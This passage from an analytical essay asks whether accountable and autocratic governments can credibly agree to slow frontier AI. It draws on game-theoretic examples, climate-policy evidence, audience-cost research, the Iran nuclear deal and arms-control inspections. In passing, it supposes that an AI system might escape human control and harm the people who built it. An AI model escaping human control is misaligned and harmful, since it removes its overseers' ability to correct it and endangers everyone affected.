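Even if the theory is right, small coalitions may sometimes want public goods. In the example, the coalition of 1,000 would choose the project over the money if the project were worth more than $100,000 to each member. Few public projects are worth that much to anyone, but preventing a catastrophe that would kill the coalition's members might be.

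### A ruler who counts part of the damage

The worked example can show what happens when a ruler discounts harm to citizens. As before, a catastrophe costs each state 150. State A's government counts all of it, but state B's ruler expects to escape most of the harm and counts only 40%. The ruler therefore acts as if the cost were 60, which is below the threshold of about 67 under which racing is dominant. The payoffs, with A's first, are now:

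| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −32.5, 1 |
| **A races** | −12.5, −19 | −30, −12 |

If A holds back, B's ruler gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If A races, the ruler gets −12 by racing and −19 by holding back. B therefore races whatever A does. A can foresee this, so it races too, despite being accountable to its own citizens. It would do the same against a rival that doubted the danger.

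But B's ruler still prefers mutual restraint, worth 0, to mutual racing, worth −12, and so has a good reason to want an agreement. The ruler also has a small incentive to break it, since cheating on a cautious rival gains the ruler 1. Any penalty greater than 1 would make complying the better choice.

This result also depends on the ruler discounting the damage more than the prize. If B's ruler counted only 40% of both, racing against a cautious rival would be worth −5, so the ruler would hold back as long as A did. Rulers probably keep a larger share of some gains, such as military power and prestige, than of others, such as economic growth.

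The discount also matters less as the catastrophe gets worse. When the harm is 150, a ruler must count at least 44% of it for mutual restraint to be stable. When it is 1,000, about 7% is enough, and a ruler who counted more than 20% would hold back even if a rival raced. Weak accountability is therefore most dangerous when rulers could bear a disaster that would be serious for their citizens.

If the catastrophe would destroy the ruler too, the ruler counts the full 150, and the game is again a stag hunt. Even a small share of such danger can be enough to make mutual restraint stable. If 8% of the damage came from disasters the ruler couldn't escape, and the ruler counted 40% of the rest, the total would be about 67. That is just enough, though the ruler would have to be almost certain that A would hold back.

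How well rulers can protect themselves depends on the danger. A wealthy elite can move away from pollution, as Bättig and Bernauer point out, and could probably live comfortably through mass unemployment. It might survive an engineered pandemic in isolation. But an AI system that had escaped human control could harm the people who ordered its development along with everyone else. Bauschard argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese systems would obey the state.

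Fear of defeat has the opposite effect. A ruler who expects to lose power or be killed if a rival wins the race may consider defeat much worse than an elected leader would. Suppose the ruler gives full weight to the harm from a catastrophe but counts being left behind as a loss of 50 instead of 10. Mutual restraint is still stable, but the ruler will hold back only if at least 77% confident that A will too, compared with 17% before. Such a ruler may need reassurance about A's intentions more than warnings about the danger.

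### Promises and results on climate change

Accountable governments seem to look after their citizens better in some respects. Lührmann and colleagues found that infant mortality tends to be lower where accountability is higher, after controlling for corruption and fixed differences between countries. They ran this test to check whether their measure of accountability behaved as theory predicts, not to prove that accountability saves lives. Infant health is also mainly a domestic concern, so the finding doesn't show whether accountable governments will make sacrifices for a benefit shared with other countries.

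Climate change is a closer comparison. Bättig and Bernauer studied 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and separated what governments promised from what happened to emissions. They scored political commitment from 0 to 1 by whether and how quickly a country ratified the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, whether it submitted its reports, and how often it paid its contributions on time. They controlled for income, trade, exposure to climate change and other factors.

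Democracies promised more. Moving from China's level of democracy to Canada's raised the commitment score by 0.19. The effect on emissions was unclear:

| What Bättig and Bernauer measured | Effect of more democracy |
|---|---|
| Political commitment | Stronger |
| Carbon dioxide emissions per person | Somewhat lower |
| Growth in emissions per person | No clear effect |
| Emissions relative to income, including their trend | Worse |

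They also found that rich democracies had especially large gaps between promises and results. One explanation is that elected governments struggle to restrict driving. More democratic countries did worse at limiting the growth of transport emissions, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

The averages also hide large differences between countries. The United States scored 0.63 for commitment, slightly below China's 0.65 and far below Britain's 0.95. But greenhouse gas emissions per person grew by 4.4% a year in China and by 0.1% in the United States, partly because China was industrialising rapidly.

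Other research has not settled the question. Bättig and Bernauer cite two earlier studies of carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Manus Midlarsky found higher emissions per person in more democratic countries, while Nils Petter Gleditsch and Bjørn Otto Sverdrup found lower ones. Later studies have again found that democracies are more likely to join environmental agreements, but the findings on emissions still conflict.

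If premise 2 were right, weakly accountable governments should have neglected climate change much more than democracies did, because it harms ordinary citizens long before it threatens most rulers. The evidence on emissions shows no such clear difference. It suggests that a democracy's signature on an AI agreement would be weak evidence that its developers had slowed down.

The comparison with climate policy is imperfect, because cutting emissions changes how almost everyone travels, heats their home and earns a living, while restraint in frontier AI would directly affect a few companies. Most people could keep using existing systems. Democracies may therefore find it easier to keep a promise on AI than one on climate, although those companies have a lot of money to spend on resisting it.

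### Why Beijing might be cautious

Weakly accountable rulers have their own reasons to fear AI. They often stay in power by preventing anyone else from gaining independent power. An AI system that nobody controls would have such power, and so would a private company whose system was more capable than the state's.

China has regulated some uses of AI early and firmly. It introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on synthetic media in January 2023. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect that August, when the United States had no comparable federal law. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and their output must reflect "core socialist values".

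These rules show that Beijing will restrict a promising industry to protect its political control, but they are much weaker evidence that it would slow frontier research. The 2023 measures don't apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover a company that trained a very dangerous model for internal use.

China's leaders have expressed broader concerns. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. Both aims help the party stay in control, but they can conflict if making AI safe requires China to accept a slower pace or foreign inspectors.

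AI could also reduce a ruler's need for supporters. Rulers need soldiers, police, censors and tax collectors, who have some influence because they can refuse orders. If AI systems did their work, the winning coalition (the people whose support keeps the ruler in power) could shrink, and the ruler would have even less reason to provide public goods. This makes advanced AI more attractive to rulers who expect to control it, including elected ones who want to escape the limits on their power.

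A ruler who wants to be careful also needs accurate information. Bättig and Bernauer argue that freedom to do research, communicate and travel makes people in democracies more aware of complex and less visible risks. Weak diagonal accountability can keep warnings from the government as well as the public. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. Staff at an AI developer might be similarly reluctant to report a dangerous model if doing so would embarrass leaders who favoured the project. This may be a more serious problem than indifference, because the ruler's concern would not solve it.

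### When voters want caution and don't get it

If accountability made governments cautious, one would expect the United States to be slowing AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which surveyed 2,140 adults in late September, reports that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% think it is developing too slowly.

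Other polls had similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents in a poll that ended on 1 June.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. They also report that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. About eight in ten say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China.

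Elections are an imprecise way to turn such views into policy because people vote on many issues at once. Many who dislike the pace of AI may care more about prices or immigration. They also need a party that offers a different AI policy. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

The polls also leave it unclear how much restraint voters would support. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still object to a limit that costs jobs or lets China catch up. Climate policy shows how support can weaken when people have to change their own behaviour. Still, a government that wanted a slowdown would start with a large majority uneasy about the present pace.

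Industry lobbying can widen the gap between voters and policy. A few companies with billions of dollars at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who each have a mild preference for caution. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes strict AI regulation. In selectorate theory, such donors belong to the coalition that politicians need to satisfy, and politicians can reward them with private benefits such as favourable rules.

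But businesses do not always win or agree with one another. Bättig and Bernauer point to many cases in which environmental groups defeated business interests. They also cite the agreements protecting the ozone layer, where some companies sided with environmentalists because they stood to profit. The AI industry is divided too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Companies that already meet strict standards may welcome rules that impose the same costs on their competitors.

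## Whether promises by unaccountable governments can be believed

In the example where state B's ruler counts only 40% of the harm from a catastrophe, the ruler would like an agreement on mutual restraint but would gain 1 by cheating on a cautious rival. Such a ruler could promise restraint sincerely and still break the promise later. According to premise 3 of the pessimistic argument, weakly accountable governments are normally in this position, and other states shouldn't rely on their promises because nobody at home can punish these governments for breaking their word.

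### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who loses his nerve. He wants to release his victim, but the victim could then go to the police. The victim promises to stay silent, but once he is free he will have no reason to keep the promise. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a crime of his own, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper if he had none to confess. This makes the victim's promise believable because the kidnapper can hurt him by exposing the crime if he breaks it.

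In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon used two gunslingers to show how the problem can lead to war. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff, neither can assure the other that he won't shoot when he gets the chance. The threat of retaliation, which often makes promises believable between parties who deal with each other repeatedly, doesn't help here because a gunslinger who has been shot in the back can't retaliate.

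In Fearon's formal version, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1. State A wins a war with probability p<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and p<sub>s</sub> if it strikes second, and war costs the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p<sub>f</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>, and B will keep it only if A's share is at most p<sub>s</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. Suppose war costs each state 0.15. If A wins 60% of the time when it strikes first and 40% when it strikes second, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 keeps the peace. If the figures are 80% and 20%, A needs at least 0.65 and B will allow it at most 0.35, so no division keeps the peace. Both states would still prefer some peaceful division to war if anyone could enforce it.

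A change in the balance of power can also undermine a promise. Suppose two states share 100 equally, but next year one of them will be strong enough to take 90. It would promise to keep taking only 50, since that might prevent a war now, but once it is strong it has no reason to keep the promise. If the weaker state can fight now and expect to end up with 30 after the costs of war, it does better to fight than to wait and get 10. Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power explain several apparently different causes of war. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state close to building superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

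Two democracies would also struggle to trust each other's promises if breaking an agreement could give one of them decisive power over the other. If breaking it gave only a temporary advantage, the other state could retaliate by racing too, and that threat might lead both to keep their promises. Accountability matters because citizens might punish their government for breaking a promise when the other state can't.

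### Punishment at home

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a test of endurance in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, a penalty at home that grows as the public confrontation continues. Escalation is therefore evidence that a leader is willing to fight, because a bluffing leader would be reluctant to risk the penalty. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Fearon assumed that democracies have stronger audiences and concluded that they should be able to signal their intentions more credibly.

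The same reasoning applies to promises. To deter cheating, the expected penalty for breaking a promise must exceed the gain. State B's ruler gains 1 by cheating, so if the people who could punish the ruler would learn of the violation only a quarter of the time, the penalty must exceed 4. If racing alone won 100 instead of 10, the ruler would gain 91 by cheating, and few domestic penalties would be large enough.

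Pessimists who conclude that autocrats cannot make credible promises assume that only ordinary citizens can punish a ruler. They also assume that elected leaders suffer consequences for breaking their word, which is less certain than it sounds.

### Who can punish an autocrat

In 2008, the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued that many autocrats answer to a domestic audience of party officials, generals or relatives. Three conditions have to hold for this audience to make a threat credible:

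- The elite must be able to act together against the leader, and must have reason to.
- They must disapprove of the leader for making a threat and then backing down.
- Foreign governments must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable.

Whether officials can remove a leader depends mainly on who controls the security services and appointments. In 1964, Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev with the help of the KGB, which he did not personally control. Nearly all of them kept their posts, so they had little to lose from his fall. Between 1976 and 1983, members of Argentina's military junta ousted three of its leaders. A personalist regime, in which one person controls both the security services and appointments, has no comparable check. Kim Il Sung of North Korea once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo.

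Weeks tested the argument on records of military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She examined whether the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action of its own, on the assumption that targets resist less when they believe the threat. After accounting for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute, she estimated these probabilities:

| Regime making the threat | Chance that the target resists |
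|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy in which the royal family shares power | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | about 44% |
| Personalist regime | about 48% |

The estimates are imprecise, and the ranges for most types of autocracy overlap with the figure for democracies. Only personalist regimes and autocracies in political upheaval clearly did worse than democracies. When Weeks treated all autocracies as one group, democracies had an advantage, but mostly because of these two groups.

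An elite audience may know about a secret AI project when voters do not. Senior officials are hard to deceive about a programme they help to run, even where the press is censored. But they would also share in the gains if a breakout succeeded, so they may not want to punish it. Weeks's second condition is plausible for a failed bluff, which embarrasses the country, but much less plausible when a government successfully deceives a rival.

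China's place in this scheme has probably changed. The collective leadership of the 1990s and 2000s fits the single-party type fairly well. Xi Jinping has since concentrated control over appointments and the armed forces, and in October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two generals who ranked just below Xi in the military command. Officials who can be removed so easily are poorly placed to hold a leader to a promise. On Weeks's account, Chinese promises should therefore be less credible now than 20 years ago.

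### Do elected leaders pay for breaking their word?

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the datasets used to show that democracies make more credible threats contain few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. Many entries are border incidents or military movements in which nobody demanded anything. The datasets also judge success by whether the target responded militarily, which is a poor measure because a target may mobilise its forces and then give in. In a different dataset, of about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded something and threatened force, Downes and Sechser found that threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states. Their criticism also weakens Weeks's evidence, because she relied on the same kind of records, but it removes much of the supposed advantage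 of democracies over autocracies.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises after 1945. They concentrated on cases that should have favoured the theory, such as the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain issued a clear ultimatum. They found hardly any sign that leaders or their opponents reasoned as Fearon's model assumes. Leaders usually kept their threats vague so that they could change course. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier statement. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Authoritarian opponents paid little attention to what voters might do.

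Survey experiments give more support to the theory. In 2007, Michael Tomz published an experiment in which more than 1,000 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out of the conflict, while others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group. Many respondents explained that the president had been inconsistent or had damaged the country's credibility.

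The experiment shows that people dislike empty threats when someone points them out. Snyder and Borghard doubt that news coverage makes empty threats so obvious. They also cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which the penalty for backing down was much smaller when the president justified it with new information. A government that wanted to leave an AI agreement could easily cite secret intelligence that the other side was cheating, and few voters could check.

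The penalty also varies among democracies. Using 35 years of data on military disputes, the political scientists Potter and Baum found that voters learn about foreign policy failures only when a country has both widely available media and a robust opposition. If either is missing, an elected leader has little to fear from making an empty threat.

Most of this research is about threats, and Snyder and Borghard explicitly leave promises aside. A leader who fails to carry out a threat looks weak, but one who secretly breaks a promise of restraint may look strong, at least to voters who distrust the rival. Audience costs are therefore likely to be weaker for an AI agreement than for a military threat, and vague wording would weaken them further. Under the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September, the companies are supposed to press ahead and regulate themselves, and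 it would be difficult to show that anyone had broken it.

### Alliances, trade and torture

Research on agreements applies more closely to AI than research on threats does. In 1996, Kurt Taylor Gaubatz compared how long military alliances had lasted since the early nineteenth century. Alliances between democracies lasted longer than others, but a democracy's alliances with non-democracies were not unusually durable. A durable alliance may still fail when it is needed. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid once war began.

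Brett Ashley Leeds examined cooperation more generally in 1999, using records of events between pairs of states during the Cold War. She reasoned that democratic leaders can commit themselves more credibly but find it harder to change policy when circumstances change, while autocrats are more flexible but less bound. She therefore expected mixed pairs, of one democracy and one autocracy, to cooperate least, because the democracy would be tied to an agreement that its partner could easily leave. Pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies did both cooperate more than mixed pairs. The United States and China are a mixed pair.

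Evidence on trade supports the same conclusion. Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff found in 2002 that democracies were about twice as likely as autocracies to form preferential trade agreements after the Second World War, and that pairs of democracies were about four times as likely as pairs of autocracies. Their explanation was that when prices rise, voters can't easily tell whether their government has protected a favoured industry or the world economy has deteriorated. A trade agreement gives other countries a reason to complain publicly if the government cheats, so an honest leader can use it to avoid undeserved blame.

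An AI agreement could help voters in a similar way if inspectors published their findings. But Mansfield and colleagues studied which states sign agreements, not whether they keep them. Trade violations also hurt identifiable foreign companies that have good reason to complain, while a secret training run might hurt nobody until it produced a dangerous system.

Some autocracies sign agreements they don't intend to keep. In 2011, James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argued that governments that torture their opponents join the UN Convention against Torture to show that they are determined to stay in power at any cost. In their account, the convention makes losing power more dangerous for a torturer, since a later government or a foreign court might prosecute, so a ruler who signs and keeps torturing discourages opponents from resisting. Hollyer and Rosendorff found that authoritarian governments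 that tortured more were more likely to sign, that they continued to torture afterwards, and that leaders who signed tended to stay in office longer.

In their account, the signature was a credible signal to domestic opponents, but it was unrelated to compliance. A ruler might similarly sign an AI agreement to gain status, obtain chips or slow a rival. How much a signature reveals depends on how much the signer gives up by signing, and a ruler who expects no inspections gives up very little.

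### Why high compliance may mean little

Governments keep most of the international agreements they sign, but George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that this may be only because states sign agreements that require what they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would do without it. Deeper agreements create a greater temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishments. A record of compliance with shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a deep one.

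Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than ten times the compute of today's largest, and neither had planned to exceed that limit within three years. Both would comply for those three years without slowing down. Their compliance would not show whether they would respect a limit set at today's level, which would constrain them far more.

Compliance with a treaty can depend more on which states join than on the treaty itself. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were much less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein re-examined the evidence in 2005 and concluded that most of the difference arose because the countries that accepted the rule were already inclined and able to avoid restrictions.

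Selection also affects the comparison between regimes. If democracies sign mainly agreements that suit them, their good record reflects compatible interests more than reliability. The same applies to the agreements autocracies have kept. Evidence of reliability would be a government keeping an agreement after doing so had become against its interests, and such cases are much rarer.

### The Iran nuclear deal

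Democracies have commitment problems too, because a new government may oppose what the last one agreed to. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and a president whose party holds a narrow majority can rarely expect that. Presidents therefore make most international commitments without the Senate, which their successors can usually drop. Julian Nyarko found in 2019 that American commitments made as treaties lasted longer than those made as executive agreements, but this may be partly because presidents choose treaties for the commitments they expect to last.

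Even a treaty does not bind a president who wants to leave. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice and withdrew from it in 2002 without a vote in Congress.

The nuclear deal with Iran shows how these problems combine. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the level used in weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. International inspectors would check that Iran complied.

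President Barack Obama did not submit the deal as a treaty, and his government described it as a set of political commitments. A treaty would have needed the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which he could not have won. That September, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, too few to overcome a filibuster. Before the deal was complete, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

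Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, and Trump's administration had twice certified this to Congress in 2017. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its uranium stockpile, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. When Joe Biden's administration tried to restore the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not leave again, which American negotiators could not give.

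Trump faced no obvious audience costs for withdrawing from the Iran nuclear deal. In a CNN poll published around the time of the withdrawal, 63% of Americans said the country should stay in the deal, but Trump had campaigned against it, and many of the voters he depended on agreed with him. He was keeping his own campaign promise by breaking a commitment Obama had made. Leaders face audience costs when they break their own commitments, so these costs do little to protect an agreement after an election brings its opponents to power.

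The agreement's penalties were also unequal. If any participant reported a serious violation by Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism, known as snapback, to restore sanctions in 2025. Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States for leaving. It responded by exceeding the deal's limits on enrichment, which hurt the European governments that had stayed and gave Iran's enemies another reason to attack.

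In this case, Iran, the less accountable government, kept its promise longer. That doesn't make its promises trustworthy in general, since it had hidden an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and another at Fordow until 2009. It complied after 2015 while inspectors were watching and it expected economic benefits. But the case is hard to reconcile with the claim that accountability determines whose promises last. A Chinese government considering an AI agreement would have good reason to ask whether the agreement would survive the next American election.

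### Long rule and succession

An autocrat who expects to rule for decades may have more reason to keep promises than an elected leader does. Suppose cheating brings a leader an immediate gain of 5 but a loss of 1 each year from reduced cooperation. A leader with three years left in office gains 2 overall by cheating, while one who expects to stay for ten years loses 5. The long-serving ruler will also have to deal personally with the governments that the cheating harmed.

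Xi Jinping has led China's Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 China removed the presidency's two-term limit. No election in 2028 or 2032 would threaten an agreement with him. He could also enforce it without a legislature's consent, and domestic opponents would find it hard to campaign against it. These advantages depend on his wanting to keep the agreement, because the same powers would let him abandon it.

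Promises that depend on one ruler also end with his rule. Xi Jinping turned 73 in 2026 and has no designated successor. An aging ruler has fewer years left to benefit from a reputation for keeping promises, so he has less reason to keep them unless he cares about the country's position after he is gone. A succession can then change policy more abruptly than an election. Within a month of Mao Zedong's death in 1976, his successors had arrested the most prominent defenders of his policies, and within a few years they had begun to dismantle much of his economic system. A reversal can also help cooperation. The Korean armistice was signed less than five months after Joseph Stalin died in 1953.

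Research on alliances supports this concern. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found in 2009 that states were more likely to break an alliance when a new leader drew support from different groups than the previous one. The effect was strong in non-democracies and weak in democracies. Democratic institutions seem to preserve many commitments through changes of government, though they did not preserve the Iran deal. A long-ruling autocrat may therefore be more predictable than an American president over the next five years but less predictable over the next 20.

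For AI, the shorter period may matter more. One ruler's interests could be enough to sustain an agreement that gives researchers a few years to make systems safer. An indefinite moratorium would have to survive several American elections and at least one Chinese succession.

### How the United States might make its promises credible

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them as independent states. They mean restraint in how a government uses powerful AI, whereas a pacing agreement limits how fast a government develops it. The underlying problem is similar, because rivals that fear for their survival may attack first or develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

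Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders change, and so do their aims, especially once overwhelming power is within reach. A change of leadership ended the Iran deal without any great shift in power. With advanced AI, both shifts could happen together.

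In one game-theoretic model of promises, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The United States first makes a promise, with a penalty m for breaking it. The rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive government values exploiting that advantage at V.

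Suppose the gain from breaking a promise, V, is 100 and the penalty, m, is 30. An aggressive government makes the same promise as a restrained one, waits, and then breaks it for a net gain of 70, so the rival cannot tell from the promise which kind of government it faces. If m is 120, the aggressive government still makes the promise but is better off keeping it. In the basic model, a promise is credible only if the penalty at least equals the gain, so it works by changing what the government wants to do, without revealing the government's character.

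Spending money in advance does not make a government's promise more believable in this model. An aggressive government that pays 30 to look peaceful still gains 100 by exploiting its advantage afterwards, because it cannot recover the 30 whatever it does. It may be more willing to pay than a restrained government, since it has more to gain from preventing an attack.

Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could be a large enough penalty. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit, and foreign governments lose their power to retaliate against a state once it becomes dominant. They cite a survey experiment from which Takei (2025) concluded that audience costs can make reassurances credible, but a penalty large enough for ordinary diplomacy could still be far too small to hold a dominant state to its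 promise.

Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the use of force. US presidents have often used force without its prior approval, and existing reform proposals might not cover an AI attack. One bill defined significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, which would exclude an attack that took an hour and involved no soldiers. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can notify only eight congressional leaders of a covert action. Patell and Guest propose narrowing such exceptions. These measures would strengthen horizontal accountability, so they depend on Congress using its powers, and V-Dem recorded a steep fall in legislative constraints on the president in 2025.

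Patell and Guest's more ambitious proposals use the same approach as Schelling's kidnap victim, who gives someone else the means to punish him. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Another mechanism would automatically disable important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, after an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this mechanism to the snapback clause in the Iran deal.

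Such penalties do not depend on voters caring about promises to foreigners, so an autocracy could use them too. Patell and Guest discuss only American commitments and leave agreements between several countries to later research, but two states could each deposit chips with a third. This undermines the argument that weakly accountable governments cannot make believable promises, because a ruler who faces no punishment at home can still agree to a penalty imposed from abroad.

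But the deposit has to be worth more than the gain from cheating. If racing alone won 100, the chips would have to be worth more than 91 to state B's ruler, even if exposure were certain. Few governments would put so much in foreign hands, and a state that had gained a decisive advantage might take them back by force. Older chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the parties would have to keep adding to the deposit. And the country holding the chips would need to know when someone had broken the agreement.

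Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure what the United States can or will do. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if it were overpowered and 40 if it attacked first. It would attack only if it put the chance of being overpowered above 40%. Measures that reduced its estimate from 50% to 30% would prevent the attack, even if it still didn't trust the United States. An agreement to slow AI development has a similar threshold. In the worked example with C at 150, state A holds back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will too, so a promise that A only half believed could be enough.

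## Detecting violations in closed countries

A penalty for breaking a promise does not deter a state that can keep the breach secret. Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument is that other states could not detect a violation in time. Weak accountability makes this more plausible, because the journalists, judges and legislators who hold a government to account also show foreigners what it is doing.

### What an open society reveals

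A Chinese analyst could learn a lot about AI development in the United States from public sources. Listed companies publish what they spend on data centres, and local authorities publish many building and power permits. Much of the rest comes out through journalists, campaigners and lawsuits. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published thermal images of more than 30 gas turbines running at xAI's data centre in Memphis, although the company had applied for permits for only 15. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made years of private emails between its founders public.

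An American analyst can learn less about China than about the United States, but China is not completely closed. Alibaba and Tencent publish financial accounts because their shares trade in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek has released its models and described how it trained them. The difference between the two countries is much larger for state projects, because Chinese journalists can't freely investigate them and an engineer could go to prison for exposing them. The United States can also keep a program secret for a long time. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave the evidence to reporters in 2013.

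The more closed state can learn a lot about its rival by reading the news, but the more open state learns little unless inspectors can visit. During the Cold War, the United States therefore pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. A Chinese government might likewise think that equal inspections would require it to give up much more than it would gain.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

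Agreements to limit arms could save a great deal, since the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states keep inspectors out, even though inspections could expose secret cheating, because someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Inspections that reassure one side may therefore endanger the other, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency–security trade-off.

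In their model, state B can try to arm in secret, and state A can respond by arming, imposing sanctions or attacking. Under an agreement, B stays unarmed and A gives it better terms in return. A must have a good enough chance of noticing an attempt to cheat that B prefers to comply. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, this condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the probability that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the probability that A notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is B's gain from success, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and therefore the largest reward A could offer B for complying. The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

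With invented values of 20 for S, 100 for G, 2 for k and 0.1 for λ, A must notice at least a third of attempts. If B could arm twice as fast, making λ 0.2, A would have to notice about 88% of them.

There is also a limit to how intrusive inspections can be. If they reveal too much about B, A does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Suppose A would attack if inspections were intrusive enough to catch more than 60% of B's attempts to arm. If B arms slowly, any detection rate between a third and 60% can support an agreement. If B arms quickly, A needs a detection rate of at least 88% but B can safely allow only 60%, so they can't reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

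If inspections revealed nothing useful for an attack, B would lose nothing in this model by accepting even perfect monitoring, so an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The main results also hold when both states can arm and inspect each other.

The trade-off is usually worse for closed states. Coe and Vaynman compare a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites to one where the government controls the press and the army owns the sites. Inspectors in the first country learn little that isn't already public. In the second, they may discover corruption, economic weakness or dissent among officers, which a ruler would want to hide from domestic enemies as well as foreign ones.

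### Iraq, warships and satellites

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. They wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even though he no longer had the weapons they were looking for. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had them, and the United States invaded in 2003.

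Democracies have refused inspections too. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Inspectors would have had to visit civilian aircraft factories, because these could switch to making bombers. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

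Better surveillance from outside can make inspections unnecessary. Talks on freezing American and Soviet missile forces failed in 1964. By 1972, the two countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite well enough to agree to limit them in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

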